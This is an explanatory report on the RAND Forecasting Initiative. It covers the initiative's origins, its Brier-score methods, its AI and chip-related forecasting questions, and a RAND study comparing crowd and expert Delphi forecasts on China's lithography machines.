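# The RAND Forecasting Initiative and RAND's Work on AI and Emerging Technology Policy

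## RAND's AI research and the place of the forecasting programme in it

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) was a public programme for predicting events that policymakers care about. RAND, a nonprofit policy research institute based in Santa Monica, California, ran it from 2024 until it ended in 2026. Members of the public, outside specialists and RAND staff each put a probability on an event, such as an election result or a company's quarterly profit, and the programme combined their estimates into a single figure. Its website, which RFI calls a "permanent read-only archive", still holds the old questions, their outcomes and the forecasters' rankings. Some questions concerned artificial intelligence and the chips it runs on, and RFI sat in the same division of RAND as the institute's main centre for AI research.

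### RAND and Jason Matheny

RAND does most of its research for governments. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue for the 2025 financial year at $469.7 million. The largest single share, $82.1 million, came from the Pentagon's central offices and other national security agencies. Contributions and foundation grants together made up $91.4 million, or about a fifth. Philanthropy accounts for a larger share of the funding for AI work, much of which comes from donors rather than government clients.

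Jason Matheny has been RAND's president and chief executive since July 2022, and RAND's *Leadership* page, parts of which date from July 2026, still lists Matheny in the post. Matheny's previous job was leading policy on technology and national security at the White House, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) held by Congress. Two earlier posts are more relevant to forecasting. One was at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA ran a tournament in which university teams competed to predict world events, and Matheny managed it before becoming IARPA's director. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won by recruiting thousands of amateurs, picking out the most accurate and pooling their estimates, a method close to the one RFI used a decade later. The other post was at Georgetown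 University, where Matheny was founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *Jason Matheny* page.

RFI grew out of Foretell, a CSET forecasting site whose first season was in 2020. INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) succeeded it in 2022. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) credits INFER to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research, and the software company Cultivate Labs, with seed money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. RAND took over the programme in February 2024 and launched it as RFI that September. Cultivate Labs stayed on to run the platform.

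### The division that housed both

RFI was part of RAND Global and Emerging Risks (GER), the division for dangers on the scale of a civilisation or a great-power conflict, such as advanced AI, engineered pathogens, climate change and rivalry with China. RAND named Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, as head of GER on 12 March 2026 (RAND, 2026). His predecessor, Jim Mitre, had been promoted in January to chief research officer, in charge of what RAND describes as its US-based research enterprise (RAND, 2026).

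Most of the division's centres focus on a subject, such as China or the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) has the widest technical brief. RAND formed it on 1 October 2025 by merging two centres. The Technology and Security Policy Center had studied how AI, biotechnology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses alter competition between states, and the Meselson Center had worked on biological threats.

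Sella Nevo directs CAST. Nevo's earlier work at Google included leading a team that used machine learning to forecast floods, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). Nevo later specialised in information security, particularly how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. RAND lists the security of AI systems among CAST's research areas, along with the computing power that frontier models need, the electricity supply for it, law and governance, and the overlap of AI with biology. CAST and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, run Canary, a project that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, especially those that concern biosecurity. CAST is also working towards "AI analysts" that could carry out the centre's own research at machine speed.

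CAST initiates much of this research itself, and donors fund it. RAND publishes its donor list for GER as a whole, so the list does not show which donors support CAST. RAND names the Audacious Project, Founders Pledge, Longview, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* grant gave RAND $6 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and Matheny assigned it to one of the two centres that later became CAST. Open Philanthropy had also helped to start INFER, though it gave that money before RAND was involved with INFER.

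RFI supplied a forecasting technique to colleagues who brought their own questions, and it had no subject of its own. RAND (2025) called it a "methods center". Its directors were Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes some of the projects it supported. One RAND team studied how far Russian propaganda might sway Germany before its 2025 election. Another worked on security in Africa, and a third was preparing questions on human-caused pandemics. A US government client asked about trouble spots from Syria to the South China Sea, and also about China's AI technology. The collaboration closest to CAST's concerns was a study of whether China could build its own advanced chip-making machines. AI was therefore one of several topics RFI worked on, and CAST researchers had no priority over others at RAND in using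 the forecasters.

Some people took part in both RAND's AI research and RFI. Lennart Heim, who studied AI's computing needs at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, was also one of RFI's top-ranked forecasters, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. RFI also tried to teach forecasting to RAND's analysts. It hired six of its best outside forecasters as adjuncts to mentor them and held a small internal tournament with seminars and videos.

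### From a question to a crowd forecast

The work began when a RAND researcher, or an official whom RAND advised, brought a broad question to RFI's staff, who broke it down into narrower ones with answers that somebody could check by a set date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* page calls this step "decomposing". Much of the value of a forecast depends on it, since a forecast of the narrow question is useful only if the researcher can learn something about the broad one from the answer.

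Each question had resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which answer was correct. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* (2026) concerned the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Forecasters had four ranges to choose from, from below €1.2 billion to €2.4 billion or more. Under the criteria, the answer depended on a single figure in ASML's own earnings release. The question opened on 29 January 2026 and closed on 1 April, and RFI resolved it on 16 April, after the release was published.

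Few political questions have clear-cut answers. One of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's (RFI's) *Quickfire Forecasts*, a set of short-term practice questions, was whether any country would announce a new national carbon tax or emissions trading system by the end of July 2026. It could be unclear whether a minister's speech or a draft bill would count. RFI's staff had the final say where the criteria left room for doubt.

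Forecasters gave a probability for each outcome and a short written rationale for their numbers. They could revise their forecasts as often as they liked, though only the last forecast of each day counted. RFI urged them to revise because its most accurate forecasters updated more than average. RFI passed the rationales on to government clients in regular reports, so it forbade rationales written by chatbots. Forecasters could use AI tools for research if they credited the tools.

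RFI combined all current individual forecasts into a single probability, called the crowd forecast. At first it used a plain average, but it said it planned to move to methods that gave more weight to forecasters with good records. Averaging can improve accuracy because individual errors partly cancel, as when one person is too pessimistic about a ceasefire and another is too optimistic. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares.

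Anyone could apply to join, and no expertise was necessary. About 50 Pro Forecasters formed an inner group. RFI chose them for their accuracy, paid them a monthly stipend and assigned them the topics its clients cared about most.

### How RFI kept score

For accuracy RFI used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a forecaster gave to answer $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if that answer proved correct and 0 if it did not. Then

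$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 2. On a yes/no question, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores $(0.8-1)^2 + (0.2-0)^2 = 0.08$. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Because the formula squares the errors, a confident mistake worsens the score far more than a hesitant one, but being hesitant when right also worsens it. Chris Adams, a RAND analyst who did well in the internal tournament, says in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that being right but not confident enough had hurt his score.

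The final crowd forecast on ASML put 76% on the top range, 23% on the one below it, 1% on the next and nothing on the lowest. The top range was correct, so the crowd scored 0.11 by this formula. It did much worse on the global temperature for June 2026, where the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive shows 60% on a range that turned out to be too cool and 33% on the right one, for a score of 0.81. Four guesses of 25% each would have scored 0.75. These scores are for the last day only. RFI scored people for every day they had a forecast standing, so a good early guess was worth more than a late one.

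Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between people, because some questions are much easier than others. In early 2026 the crowd put 93% on a North Korean missile test within two months. Anyone who stuck to questions like that could build up a fine average with little skill. RFI's leaderboards therefore ranked people by the relative Brier score, which sets a forecaster against the crowd on the same question. In its simplest form it is

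$$R = B_{\text{forecaster}} - B_{\text{crowd}} ,$$

and RFI kept a cumulative figure as questions resolved. Below zero means better than the crowd. If a forecaster had split the June temperature question, with 45% on each of the two middle ranges and 5% on each of the others, the Brier score would have been 0.51 and the relative score −0.30. That is a handsome lead over the crowd from somebody who gave the truth less than an even chance.

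A good relative score is evidence of skill compared with other forecasters, but it is little evidence that a forecast was good enough to act on. RFI's finding that its Pros beat the crowd consistently through the 2024 season is also a relative result. RFI had picked the Pros for their past accuracy, so their continued lead suggests skill rather than luck. The finding does not show how they would have compared with RAND's own specialists.

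### Size and closure

By the end of the programme, 3,433 forecasters had submitted 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 rationales, according to the archive. RFI and its forerunners had published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. These totals appear to include Foretell and INFER as well as the RAND years, since the archive covers seven seasons going back to 2020. For 2024 alone, the programme reported 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions from people in 66 countries.

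Any one question drew far fewer forecasters than the headline number. Only 27 people forecast ASML's income, making 61 forecasts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Delcy Rodríguez be President of Venezuela on 30 April 2026?* (2026), on a far more prominent subject, drew 90 people and 286 forecasts. Averaging still helps with 27 forecasters, but a handful of active, like-minded people can move the result.

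RFI probably stopped forecasting between the end of April and the end of July 2026. Early that year it was still opening questions that would run until 1 August, and its practice set was due to last until October. RAND's announcement of Chorev's appointment on 12 March still listed the Forecasting Initiative as part of GER. The Venezuela question stayed open until 30 April, and RFI resolved it on 12 May. Someone was still recording results after that, probably until at least mid-July, because the June temperature question has an outcome and NASA normally publishes the figure around the middle of the following month. The closure notice was online by 1 August. It is undated and gives no reason, and RAND does not appear to have explained the decision elsewhere.

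## The AI questions RAND put to its forecasters after 2024

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) archive lists 73 questions resolved between January 2025 and July 2026. Six were about AI and two about the chip industry, while most of the rest concerned wars, elections, diplomacy and economic figures. Two of the eight AI and chip questions dated from 2024. One was about whether Microsoft would announce that it was closing or moving its AI research lab in China, which it did not. The other was about the Americas' share of the world's chip revenue in 2024, which was at least 28%. The table shows the other six, along with a seventh that RFI opened but that is not among the scored ones.

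| Question, shortened | Open | Forecasts | Final crowd forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Nvidia be the world's most valuable company on 31 May 2025? | 2024 to May 2025 | 1,668 | 8% yes | No |
| Will the US bring in new export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025? | Spring to 31 December 2025 | 425 | 5% yes | No |
| Will a US federal law regulate AI before 1 January 2026? | Spring to 31 December 2025 | 579 | 1% yes | No |
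| Will US regulators authorise a medical device that uses a language model by 31 March 2026? | November 2025 to March 2026 | 377 | 1% yes | No, but doubtful |
| Will a state's AI-enabled cyberattack disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026? | 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026 | 327 | 4% yes | No |
| Will the US bring in export controls aimed at frontier model development by 31 July 2026? | 4 November 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Not archived | Not archived | Not scored |
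| How much net income will ASML report for the first quarter of 2026? | 29 January to 1 April 2026 | 61 | 76% on €2.4 billion or more | €2.4 billion or more |

None of these questions was about how capable a model would become, how it would perform on a safety test or whether it would cause an accident. The cyberattack question came closest to being about harm.

### Export controls in 2025

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of goods or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued new export controls on AI. They required licences to export advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, covered model weights, though only those of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. RFI then asked whether more controls would follow that year.

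The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered three kinds of control taking effect between 1 May and 31 December: a chip restriction that went beyond the January rule; any specific control on cloud access to AI computing, since none existed; and an expansion or modification of the January controls on model weights. The control also had to apply broadly. A worldwide rule with exemptions counted, but a rule aimed at one country or one company did not.

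The Trump administration rescinded the January rule in May, just before it was due to take full effect, and promised a replacement, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025). The question therefore measured new restrictions against a rule that the government had decided not to enforce. On a strict reading of the question, replacement chip controls milder than the January rule would not have counted, even if they had tightened the controls that applied in practice.

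RFI showed forecasters the current crowd forecast and how far it had moved since their own last forecast. On 11 December 2025, one forecaster's page, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, showed a crowd forecast of 10%, down 45 points since 9 May, so it was about 55% in May. Another forecaster's page implies it was 56% at the end of July.

| Date in 2025 | Days left | Crowd forecast | Forecast if only the calendar mattered |
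|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 236 | 55% | 55% |
| 31 July | 153 | 56% | 40% |
| 26 August | 127 | 41% | 35% |
| 24 October | 68 | 29% | 21% |
| 17 December | 14 | 9% | 5% |

The last column is a simple benchmark. It assumes that a new rule was equally likely to arrive on any day, and that forecasters learned nothing after 9 May except that it had not arrived yet. With $t$ days left, the forecast would then be

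$$P(t) = 1 - 0.45^{\,t/236} .$$

On that assumption, the crowd's forecast should have fallen to 40% by the end of July, but it did not move. Forecasters may have thought the promised replacement was getting closer, or they may not have been paying attention. The forecaster who put 34% on the question on 9 May had not updated it by 11 December. From August onwards, most of the fall seems to have happened because less time remained. Restarting the calculation from 56% on 31 July gives 31% for 24 October and 7% for 17 December, close to the actual figures.

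Individual forecasters sometimes moved much sooner than the crowd. According to a December page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, one forecaster lowered their estimate to 8% on 26 August, when the crowd was still at 41%.

The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and RFI resolved the question as No on 2 January 2026. The crowd's Brier score was an excellent 0.005 on the last day but much worse over the whole period, with a daily average of about 0.35, estimated by linear interpolation between the known forecasts. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5. In June and July, when there was still time to plan around the forecast, the crowd thought a new rule was slightly more likely than not.

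### Laws, rules and a letter to one company

The question on federal legislation had the opposite problem, because the crowd's forecast was already 1% in early June and was still 1% on a page from that December and when the question closed. The forecast was accurate, but a government client who saw it in June had no reason to check it again.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) asked forecasters whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates AI. To count, a bill had to name AI explicitly, create binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses, pass Congress, and become law. Executive orders and new agency rules under existing law did not count. In its background note, RFI also excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Both chambers had already passed it, but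 RFI reasoned that it dealt with the publication of content and did not regulate AI systems directly.

In November 2025 RFI asked another, narrower question about export controls, this time on frontier models. To qualify, a rule had to identify AI models, their weights or their training in its text as something it controlled. It also had to target models near the technological frontier and, again, apply broadly.

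Seven months later the US government used export controls on frontier models, in a way the question was not written to cover. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new model, Fable 5, and also restricted a related model, Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens, so it switched off the affected models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm HSF Kramer, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

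The order would probably not have counted, because it applied to a single company and restricted the use of finished models, whereas the question was about their weights and the computing power for developing them. RFI never had to decide publicly whether the order counted, since the programme had ended by the time the question closed on 1 August. The archive contains no outcome for the question.

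The question sensibly counted only broad rules, because otherwise a routine step against one Chinese firm could have settled a question about the direction of US policy. But Washington has come to rely on narrow measures. HSF Kramer describes the Commerce Department's growing use of "is informed" letters to tell a particular exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about sales to China. The crowd's 5% forecast for broad new controls was therefore compatible with substantial new controls of a narrower kind, which a reader who saw only the headline question could easily have missed.

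### The device that RFI seems to have missed

In *Will the FDA have authorized a medical device that incorporates LLM-based functionality*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would grant standard clearance or approval by 31 March 2026 to a device that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The crowd's final forecast was 1%. RFI resolved the question as No on 8 April, but the archived answer is probably wrong.

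By then the FDA had cleared such a device, UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. The FDA made the decision on 23 December 2025 (FDA, 2025), but the app's maker did not announce it until 25 June 2026. The maker then described UpDoc as the first medical software with language models that patients interact with directly, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods.

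UpDoc was easy to overlook, since the FDA had classed it as a drug dose calculator. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from another law firm, Steptoe, explains that the language model only conducts the conversation, while a fixed algorithm works out the dose. RFI could perhaps have defended its answer on that ground, because it had written in its background note about language models that support clinical decisions. But the criteria required only "LLM-based functionality", and a conversation with a language model seems to qualify.

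One forecaster came close to describing what happened, arguing in a rationale on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site that a device could make the deadline only if its maker had applied by September or October 2025 and had kept to a low-risk use. The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September. The forecaster also assumed that a new kind of device would need a longer review, but UpDoc avoided this because the FDA judged it substantially equivalent to a product already on the market.

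If this question had resolved Yes, the crowd's final forecast would have had a Brier score of 1.96, where 2 is the worst possible. The average final score for the five scored yes/no questions in the table would have risen from 0.004 to 0.40. With so few questions, and forecasts so close to zero, the crowd's apparent accuracy on AI depends on whether RFI resolved this question correctly.

### A cyberattack with three conditions

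The cyberattack question drew 67 forecasters. It would resolve Yes only if an attack made substantial use of AI, was attributed by a credible organisation to a state or state-linked group, and disrupted critical infrastructure in one of the G20's 19 member countries. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) defined substantial use of AI broadly. AI-written phishing emails could be enough, and so could a credible report that called the attack "AI-assisted".

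The other two conditions were harder to meet. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign with little human help. That campaign would not have counted, because the question excluded espionage without disruption. An attack in May 2026 would not have counted either if investigators had traced it to a government only in August, since every condition had to be met by 1 July. The crowd's 4% was therefore an estimate of the chance of visible, promptly attributed sabotage, and it is weak evidence of how much states were using AI to break into networks.

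### Scoring the ASML forecast

The question on ASML's net income was only indirectly about AI. RFI's background note mentioned that AI was driving demand for the company's machines, but net income also reflects costs, taxes and the timing of deliveries. The top range began at €2.4 billion, ASML's net income in the same quarter a year earlier, so forecasters were in effect judging whether the company would at least match that result.

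Profits landed in the top range, to which the crowd had given 76%. It had given 23% to the next range and 1% to the third, for a plain Brier score of 0.11. That score ignores the order of the ranges. A forecaster who gave 76% to the top range, 23% to the lowest and nothing to the second would have received the same score, despite thinking a collapse in profits far more likely.

A common alternative scores the thresholds between the ranges. ASML's four ranges have three, at €1.2, €1.8 and €2.4 billion, and each makes a yes/no question about whether income will reach it. The crowd gave 100%, 99% and 76%, and the answer was yes each time. The average of the three Brier scores is

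$$\frac{0 + 2(0.01)^2 + 2(0.24)^2}{3} \approx 0.038 .$$

The forecaster who feared a collapse would score 0.112, about three times as bad. The RAND Forecasting Initiative FAQ explains the Brier score in general terms and gives no separate rule for ordered answers, so RFI could have used either figure.

### How the choice of questions narrowed

RFI's forerunners asked about AI far more often. Over five days in April 2023, INFER resolved nine questions about AI publications, citations, software projects and skills, more than RFI resolved about AI in all of 2025 and 2026. INFER also asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023, a question about the pace of model development.

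The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) took over the theme of competition between countries in 2024. On its *Artificial Intelligence* topic page, RFI asked whether the US advantage in AI would grow or shrink. On another page from the same period, it split this into leadership in research, chips, software and skilled workers, and said that it chose its subjects while working with parts of the US government. These subjects suit forecasting because someone publishes the figures every year, and they reflect what a government would want to know about a rival. By 2025 the emphasis had moved from national rankings to what the US government would do, and only a handful of AI questions remained.

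The archive may somewhat understate the number of AI questions, because it preserves only scored questions, and RFI and its forerunners published another 111. One forecaster's *Forecasted Questions* page from 17 December 2025, which includes unfinished questions, lists ten, of which one was about AI. The others were about Ukraine, Russian invasions, mercenaries in Africa, mobile network standards and a bioengineered epidemic. These are one person's selection, but the proportion about AI is similar to that in the archive.

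The gaps probably reflect what RAND researchers and the officials they advised asked for. Questions about AI capabilities are not especially hard to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that about half of a 2025 AI Digest survey asked people to predict scores on tests related to AI research and development. Harm is harder to define, but other forecasting groups have asked about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, put it at 70%. Nobody can score those forecasts for years, whereas RFI's clients could usually see within months whether the crowd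 had been right.

RAND reported that Adams, the RAND analyst who did well in the internal tournament, preferred questions about quantities in the middle of their likely range to yes/no questions about rare events. Most of RFI's AI questions were of the second kind. Forecasters estimated how likely the US was to restrict exports or pass a law, but none of these questions covered the effects, such as whether the restriction would slow China down or the law would make AI safer.

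## Did the forecasts reach RAND's research? The study of China's chip-making machines

In autumn 2024 a RAND researcher used RFI to ask whether China would soon build its own advanced chip-making machines. About 18 months later RAND published a study comparing the crowd's answers with those of a small panel of experts. This is the clearest documented case of an RFI forecast appearing in RAND research.

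### Why China needs the machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, which fit more transistors onto a chip. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and focus it further through a layer of very pure water. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which is much harder to produce and handle. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) explains that a powerful laser hits tiny droplets of tin and turns them into plasma, which gives off the light. Air and most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors.

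ASML, the Dutch company whose profits RFI asked about in 2026, is the only maker of EUV machines fit for mass production. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 analysis by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when the US pressed the Netherlands to block a sale.

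Chinese factories can still make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times on immersion DUV machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, began producing chips of that generation in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres. The Chinese factories rely on imported DUV machines, whose export the Dutch government controls. China could therefore make more AI chips if it built its own DUV machines, and better ones if it built EUV machines.

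*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that advanced chipmaking needs high throughput (the number of wafers a machine processes in an hour) as well as precision.

### How a question about export controls became two forecasts

Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND until the end of 2024, began with the broad question of how US export controls would affect China's AI ambitions. In an interview with the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Dang described narrowing it to whether China could produce its own lithography machines by a certain date, because the controls explicitly target those machines. China could try to build them by funding its own research, finding foreign partners, hiring away engineers, taking imported machines apart or stealing designs. Dang planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts and use the results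 in proposals for keeping the US ahead in AI.

RFI opened two questions on 22 October 2024 and closed them on 30 November. One, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026. The other asked the same about EUV machines, with a threshold of 90 wafers an hour and a deadline of 1 January 2030. Both thresholds were roughly half the speed of ASML's latest models. Machines used only for research, prototyping or demonstration did not count.

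These questions suited Dang's purpose better than an earlier one on the same subject. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022) asked whether China's leading lithography firm, known as SMEE, would add a machine to its website. Anyone could check that, but a web listing is little evidence of whether a machine works in a factory.

The people who wanted the forecasts were interested in a longer time horizon, so RFI did not score the 2024 questions or count them toward the leaderboard.

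### Six experts and eighty forecasters

RAND published *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* on 7 May 2026. RAND describes it mainly as an assessment of two forecasting methods, crowd forecasting and the Delphi method, with Chinese lithography as the test case. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates anonymously, see how the group answered and then estimate again.

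The two methods have more in common than the study's title suggests. In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) expected that each expert would soon have a console linked to a computer, which would calculate the group's response and send it back. RFI's website did much the same for anyone who signed up. RAND, which invented Delphi, also published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires and controlled experiments.

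The Chinese news site Guancha gave a detailed, critical account of the study in *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* ("RAND wants to predict the future of China's lithography machines, but it asked the wrong question", 2026). According to Guancha, the Delphi panel had six members, including researchers on AI governance, a senior adviser on China policy and specialists in chip supply chains. They completed three rounds in one day. The crowd of 80 people had five weeks to forecast and revise, and RFI had recognised about half of them for their forecasting accuracy.

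| Question | Delphi panel, as Guancha reports it | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion DUV machines, at least 140 wafers an hour, before 2026 | 25% | 37% |
| Chinese EUV machines, at least 90 wafers an hour, before 2030 | 10% | 45% |

The crowd and the panel disagreed more about EUV. The crowd thought China was more likely to build an EUV machine than the easier one, presumably because it had four more years to do it, but the panel thought four more years was far too little time.

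*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (ThinkTankWeekly, 2026), a short summary of the study, reports that both groups named similar factors, so the groups seem to have differed mostly in how they weighed those factors. The experts thought that little about DUV was still secret. Several companies sell the light sources, the chemistry of the optical materials is public, and China owns ASML machines it can study. But the lenses, moving stages, control software and light-sensitive chemicals all have to mature together, and the experts thought there was too little time for that. On EUV, they pointed out that ASML had needed more than 20 years and that Japan had given up despite its strength in optics.

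Many in the crowd thought that political will and money could make up for the lack of time. They cited how quickly China had caught up in 5G, quantum computing and electric cars. Guancha wrongly lists a Chinese EUV prototype among their reasons. The prototype became public at the end of 2025, a year after the crowd had stopped forecasting.

Guancha has doubts about both groups. One expert first gave the EUV machine a 75% chance, but by the third round all six experts were between 10% and 15%. They may have persuaded each other, or the dissenter may have given way. RAND had added an open discussion after the first round, which weakens the protection anonymity is supposed to give.

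Nearly two-thirds of the crowd were under 36, and 57% had no more than a bachelor's degree. Guancha's description of them as mostly people in their twenties with no experience of the chip industry goes beyond these figures, and Guancha itself reports that RAND did not know what the forecasters did for a living.

### The crowd agreed with the experts until November

On 5 November 2024, two weeks after the DUV question opened, a forecaster's page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site showed a crowd forecast of 25%, the same figure the panel gave. The crowd forecast later rose to 37%, and Guancha reports that people who first forecast in the final week pushed it up.

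Newcomers could raise the forecast by 12 points only if there were many of them or they gave very high probabilities. If, for example, half of the 80 had forecast by 5 November and never changed their minds, the other half would have had to average 49% to bring a simple average up to 37%.

The entire gap between the two methods on this question opened in less than four weeks. If RFI had closed the question on 5 November, RAND would have had no difference to report. The missing scores may have contributed, since forecasters who joined late had nothing to lose by making a bold guess, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

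### One outcome cannot rank two methods

The deadline for the DUV question passed four months before the study came out, and RAND treated the answer as No, which is very probably correct. Guancha mentions unconfirmed claims that an SMEE machine could process close to 200 wafers an hour, but the AI Futures Project found that this machine exists mostly in statements and rumours. A rival, Yuliangsheng, was testing a machine at SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, in September 2025 and aiming for mass production in 2027 at the earliest. The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has disclosed throughput figures for the Chinese immersion machine it covered.

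The panel had given the lower probability, so its forecast was closer to the outcome. Guancha puts the panel's lead at 12 percentage points, which is just 37 minus 25. ThinkTankWeekly calls the panel slightly more accurate.

A hypothetical example shows how little this proves. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%. One forecaster says 5% and another says 10%, and the event does not happen. The first gets a Brier score of 0.005 and the second 0.02, so the forecaster who was wrong about the odds wins. That will happen nine times out of ten. Only the long-run averages put the two in the right order:

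$$\text{5\% forecast: } 0.9(0.005) + 0.1(1.805) = 0.185$$

$$\text{10\% forecast: } 0.9(0.020) + 0.1(1.620) = 0.180$$

When an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast scores best, so a forecast of 0% on Chinese DUV machines would have beaten both of RAND's groups.

The actual forecasts were further apart, so the outcome is some evidence about which was right. The panel gave No a probability of 75% and the crowd gave it 63%. A reader who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now favour the panel's by 0.75 to 0.63, a probability of about 54%. If the panel's probabilities were the true ones, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the panel's favour would take roughly 90 independent questions with the same gap, on average.

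The EUV question will be more informative. The result will favour the panel's figure by about 1.6 to 1 if no qualifying machine exists by 2030, and the crowd's by 4.5 to 1 if one does.

Even 90 questions would not show whether a difference in results came from the methods or from the people who used them. The panel was made up of experts who had a discussion and a single day, while the crowd was larger and had five weeks. The wording of the questions may also have differed. Guancha says they assumed that US export controls would continue, but the versions on RFI's site don't include that condition. A better test would randomly assign similar people to each method, which is close to what Sackman asked for in 1974.

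The RAND recommendations that ThinkTankWeekly mentions are for researchers to keep collecting data and to train forecasters, which fits a study of methods. Dang had hoped the forecasts would help shape policy on AI competition, but this evidence suggests they mostly influenced advice about forecasting.

### Did RFI ask the right question?

Guancha's main complaint is that China may not need its own lithography machines for some time. It cites the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which found that China already has hundreds of ASML's DUV machines. About 90 of them, bought in 2024, could support production of millions of 7-nanometre wafers. On this view, RAND should have asked how far China can stretch the machines it owns through repairs and better processes.

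This objection is fair if the DUV forecast is treated as a forecast of China's chip supply, but it is weaker against Dang's project, which was about the effect of export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to stop China from importing the immersion machines it can still buy. Domestic production matters more as such controls tighten.

Six weeks after the study appeared, the AI Futures Project criticized the forecasts from RFI and Metaculus, another forecasting site, on different grounds. It called them useful but sensitive to wording, and said they lacked detailed reasoning and supporting data.

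The example of bad wording is a 2023 Metaculus question, *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?*, on which 27 forecasters gave a median answer of November 2027. The AI Futures Project objects that the question depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which a single prototype might satisfy. RFI had guarded against that by excluding prototypes and setting a minimum speed.

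But RFI's criteria still did not specify how fine a pattern the machine had to print, how many of its chips had to work or how many machines China had to build. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports a Chinese production target of five DUV machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML. Five machines that processed 140 wafers an hour could have been enough for a Yes, though China imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024.

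The AI Futures Project chose stricter milestones, asking when Chinese machines would be in large-scale commercial use, making 7-nanometre chips with DUV or 5-nanometre chips with EUV. It first estimated the dates by assuming that China would need as long as the pioneers did. For DUV, 30 years passed between the first research tool in 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when SMEE began, gives 2032. Its second method was to match China's prototypes to old ASML models and count forward from there.

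| Basis of the estimate | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| How long the industry took | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
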